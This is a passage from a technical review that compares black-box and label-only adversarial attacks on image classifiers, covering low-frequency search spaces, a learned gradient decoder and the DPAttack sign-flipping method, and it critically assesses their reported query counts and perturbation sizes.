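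This match may be a coincidence. The two attacks also differed in their goals, the information available to them, and how their cutoffs were chosen. We don't know whether the pixel version could also have worked with one query per iteration. If it could, the search space would account for about half of the apparent gain on a ratio scale. If it couldn't, needing fewer queries per iteration is itself a benefit of the smoother space.

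The gain also depends on how small the perturbation must be. The medians count queries until the perturbation's ℓ2 length falls below 12.27. Guo and colleagues also compared the queries needed to reach a shorter average length of about 7, and there the low-frequency attack reduced the mean from 14,217 to 2,926, a factor of 4.9. The low-frequency attack needed fewer than 3,000 queries to match the average squared error that the pixel version had after 30,000, a factor of more than 10.

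The pixel version made no progress within the query budget against two simple defences, JPEG compression and a reduction to 3 bits per colour. The low-frequency version reduced the average squared error to about the success threshold of 0.001 within 30,000 queries. Both defences remove fine detail, so a boundary attack that searches in pixel space, drawing independent noise for each pixel, wastes most of its steps.

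### A learned low-rank space under four attacks

In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) add a learned decoder to four existing attacks. They start from the idea that adversarial perturbations are "low-rank", a term they use in two senses.

If a network is linear around the image, each class score has one gradient there, and the smallest successful perturbation is a multiple of the difference between two of these gradients. The perturbation therefore lies in a space with no more dimensions than there are classes (1,000 for ImageNet). This is of little direct use to a black-box attacker, because the space differs for each image and finding it requires gradients that the attacker lacks.

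The second sense treats each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix. Singular value decomposition writes a 224 × 224 matrix as a sum of 224 layers. Each layer combines one column pattern with one row pattern and is weighted by a number called a singular value. A matrix has low rank if a few layers account for most of it. A low-rank perturbation need not be smooth. The vertical stripes that Square Attack starts with can change at every pixel from left to right, but they need only one layer per colour.

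Liu, Shi and colleagues took perturbations from a white-box attack on 1,000 images and rebuilt them from the 20% of components with the largest singular values. The median ℓ2 length rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. Dropping components can only shorten a perturbation, so the researchers presumably lengthened the rebuilt perturbations until they fooled the network. If the loss is close to linear, the retained components contained about 87% of the original perturbation's squared length.

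That result is less striking than it sounds, because the top fifth of the layers would contain about 54% of the squared length even for random noise. This is because the decomposition computes the best layers from the matrix itself. The retained layers also have about 18,000 free values per colour, or 36% of the original number. The result suggests that perturbations have more structure than noise, but it doesn't identify a small space that an attacker could search without knowing the gradient.

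The attack itself doesn't limit the rank of the perturbation. It builds a search space from a reference network as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of a known network, DenseNet-121, on 9,000 images that are not among those to be attacked.
2. Multiply each gradient by a map of the image regions that most influenced the network's prediction.
3. Train an autoencoder to reconstruct both the original and the multiplied gradients from a smaller array.
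4. During the attack, draw random values in the smaller array, decode them to full size, and use the results as the attack's random directions.

The decoder works with any attack that uses random directions. Besides HopSkipJump, Liu, Shi and colleagues tested Sign-OPT, the label-only attack compared with Bayes-Attack earlier, and RamBoAttack, which adds a block-by-block search for cases where noisy gradient estimates point it in the wrong direction. The table gives median ℓ2 lengths for untargeted attacks without and with the decoder, on 100 images per network. The decoder used region maps from Grad-CAM, and maps made in three other ways gave similar results.

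| Target | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | RamBoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 → 1.07 | 5.57 → 1.71 | 1.88 → 1.10 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 → 1.40 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 2.05 → 1.32 |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 2.64 → 0.82 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 2.53 → 1.04 |
| ResNet-34, car models | 2.94 → 2.51 | 3.09 → 2.23 | 2.73 → 1.79 |

The decoder shortens the perturbation in all 12 cases, by factors of 1.2 to 5.5. The size of this effect relative to the optimizer's depends on the target. On the vision transformer, adding the decoder to Sign-OPT reduces the median by a factor of 3.3, and switching from Sign-OPT to HopSkipJump over pixels reduces it by a factor of 3.4. Doing both reduces it by a factor of only 5.2, so the gains overlap strongly, with an interaction of 0.47.

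On the bird images, the three optimizers perform almost equally over pixels, and most of the improvement comes from the decoder. The decoder also changes their ranking. Sign-OPT produces the longest perturbations over pixels but the shortest with the decoder, so the pixel-space ranking would not have predicted which attack works best in the learned space.

These results give little information about small query budgets, because Liu, Shi and colleagues ran each attack until it was close to convergence, with up to 20,000 queries for RamBoAttack. As in the AdvSplat experiments, the pixel searches had evidently not found the best perturbations available. The paper does report one large saving in queries, on the bird images. To fool the network on 34% of these images with perturbations of ℓ2 length at most 2, HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries over pixels but fewer than 1,000 with the decoder.

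The fourth attack is the score-based bandit attack, whose median perturbation length on ImageNet fell from 10.55 to about 4.0. This is the only one of the four comparisons with a structured baseline, since Liu, Shi and colleagues used a version that already searches over tiles. But the baseline is surprisingly weak. Half the images needed a perturbation longer than 10.55 after up to 10,000 queries, while Andriushchenko and colleagues' results with the same budget imply that the tiled bandit attack failed on at most 16% of ResNet-50 images within a length of 5. The two papers attacked different ImageNet classifiers, but the bird classifier is also a ResNet-50, and the baseline median there was 11.18. Liu, Shi and colleagues kept the attack's default settings, so tuning might have closed part of the gap.

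None of the label-only experiments includes plain tiles or cosine waves, which would be the most useful control. Some of the learned decoder's benefit could come from smoothness alone, since low-frequency waves had already helped Sign-OPT without any reference network in Shukla, Sahu and colleagues' tests.

The decoder's success with unrelated training images makes this more plausible. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, the median for HopSkipJump was 1.81 over pixels and 0.58 with a decoder trained on gradients for ImageNet photographs. It rose only to 0.75 with photographs of faces and 0.79 with photographs of cars. The choice of reference network also made only a modest difference on the vision transformer, where the median ranged from 1.24 with ResNet-50 to 1.43 with Inception-v3. A decoder that transfers this well has probably learned general properties of image gradients,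 possibly including smoothness.

Liu, Shi and colleagues tested one linear space, and it did no better than pixels. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main directions among the reference gradients and kept 9,024 of those directions. However, 9,000 gradients span at most 9,000 dimensions, so unless the method treated the colour channels separately, this kept everything in the sample, including the noise. Keeping a few hundred directions might have worked better. This result doesn't show that tiles or waves would also fail.

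The attacker could also start by trying adversarial images made to fool the reference network, as in Suya and colleagues' test of Square Attack with surrogates. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether a learned search space is the best way to use the outside information.

### Starting patterns and search rules in DPAttack

The label-only attack RayS searches the vertices of the ℓ∞ box for the sign pattern with the shortest distance to the decision boundary. It starts with every sign positive and divides the list of pixel values into two equal parts, then four, then eight, and so on. At each stage, it flips the signs in one part at a time and keeps a flip if the distance falls. ADBA uses the same divisions but compares pairs of flips directly, which avoids the queries RayS uses to measure each distance precisely.

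In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed both the starting pattern and the search rule. Their attack, DPAttack, divides the original image into small blocks, applies the DCT to each, and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. It then draws random noise with the same variances, converts it back to pixels, and keeps only the signs. This needs no queries or outside data. Photographs vary mostly at low frequencies, so the starting pattern is coarse, with many neighbouring pixels sharing the same sign.

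The new search rule treats each run of equal signs as a single unit and flips groups of these units, starting with large groups. With blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, an ImageNet image has about 11,000 units instead of about 150,000 separate values.

An ablation on a vision transformer tests each of several starting patterns with both ADBA's search rule and the new one. The success rates below are for 500 queries.

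| Starting pattern | ADBA's rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| Alternating blocks | 63.5% | 82.5% |
| DCT-based | 75.5% | 85.5% |

In the first and last rows, changing only the starting pattern or only the search rule has no effect, but changing both adds 10 percentage points. Each figure comes from about 200 images, so the difference is roughly 2.5 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent.

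However, we can't read the rows as search spaces and the columns as optimizers. The starting pattern only determines where the search begins under ADBA's rule, but under the new rule it also determines which pixels change together, and so the search space. An all-positive pattern has only one run, so the new rule has no structure to use and behaves like the old one. An experiment could separate the two roles by taking its units from the DCT-based pattern but starting the search with every sign positive.

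The coarse structure seems to matter more than the exact frequency statistics. Under the new rule, simple alternating blocks come within 3 percentage points of the DCT-based pattern, a difference well within the sampling error. Their starting distances on ResNet-50 are also similar, with a median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary of 0.069 for the DCT-based pattern and 0.072 for alternating blocks, compared with 0.341 for Gaussian noise. With the best fixed block size and ε = 0.05, DPAttack fools ResNet-50 on 37% of images within 10 queries. Bayes-Attack reached at least that rate on ResNet-50 within six queries, five of which were random tiles.

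Liu, Zhang and colleagues justify their frequency statistics by arguing that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies at which photographs vary most. This argument is also weaker for some networks than for others. For brightness, which affects the predictions far more than colour does, the correlation between sensitivity and variation is 0.81 on the vision transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50. DPAttack still works well on ResNet-50, as it would if any coarse pattern were enough.

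Gradient measurements show why choosing blocks isn't simple. Among the strongest 2% of gradient entries, runs of equal sign are only about one pixel long in convolutional networks and two pixels long in vision transformers, so a tile can't match these entries individually. Tiling can still produce the earlier gains because it requires only a small positive correlation within each tile.

The full attack helped most with very few queries. These results are for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, using the version of DPAttack that chooses its block size during the attack.

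| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Success within 1,000 | Failure-adjusted mean at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 20.5% | 829 |
| RayS | 16.5% | 89.5% | 384 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 93.5% | 217 |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 97.5% | 153 |

HopSkipJump performs far worse than the other three attacks, all of which flip the signs of groups of pixels. Its random directions vary every pixel separately, and it was designed to shorten a perturbation rather than to search the corners of a box, so its result reflects a different search space as well as a different optimizer. ADBA and RayS use the same divisions and the same all-positive start, so the factor of 1.8 between them is a fairly direct measure of the benefit of ADBA's better search rule. DPAttack improves on ADBA by a further factor of 1.4 through the combined effect of its starting pattern and search units.

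Most of DPAttack's advantage disappears on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. With 1,000 queries, the failure-adjusted mean is 608 for DPAttack and 614 for ADBA. A fixed block size lowers DPAttack's mean to 567, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues chose that size for its high success rate, so part of the improvement may come from tuning.
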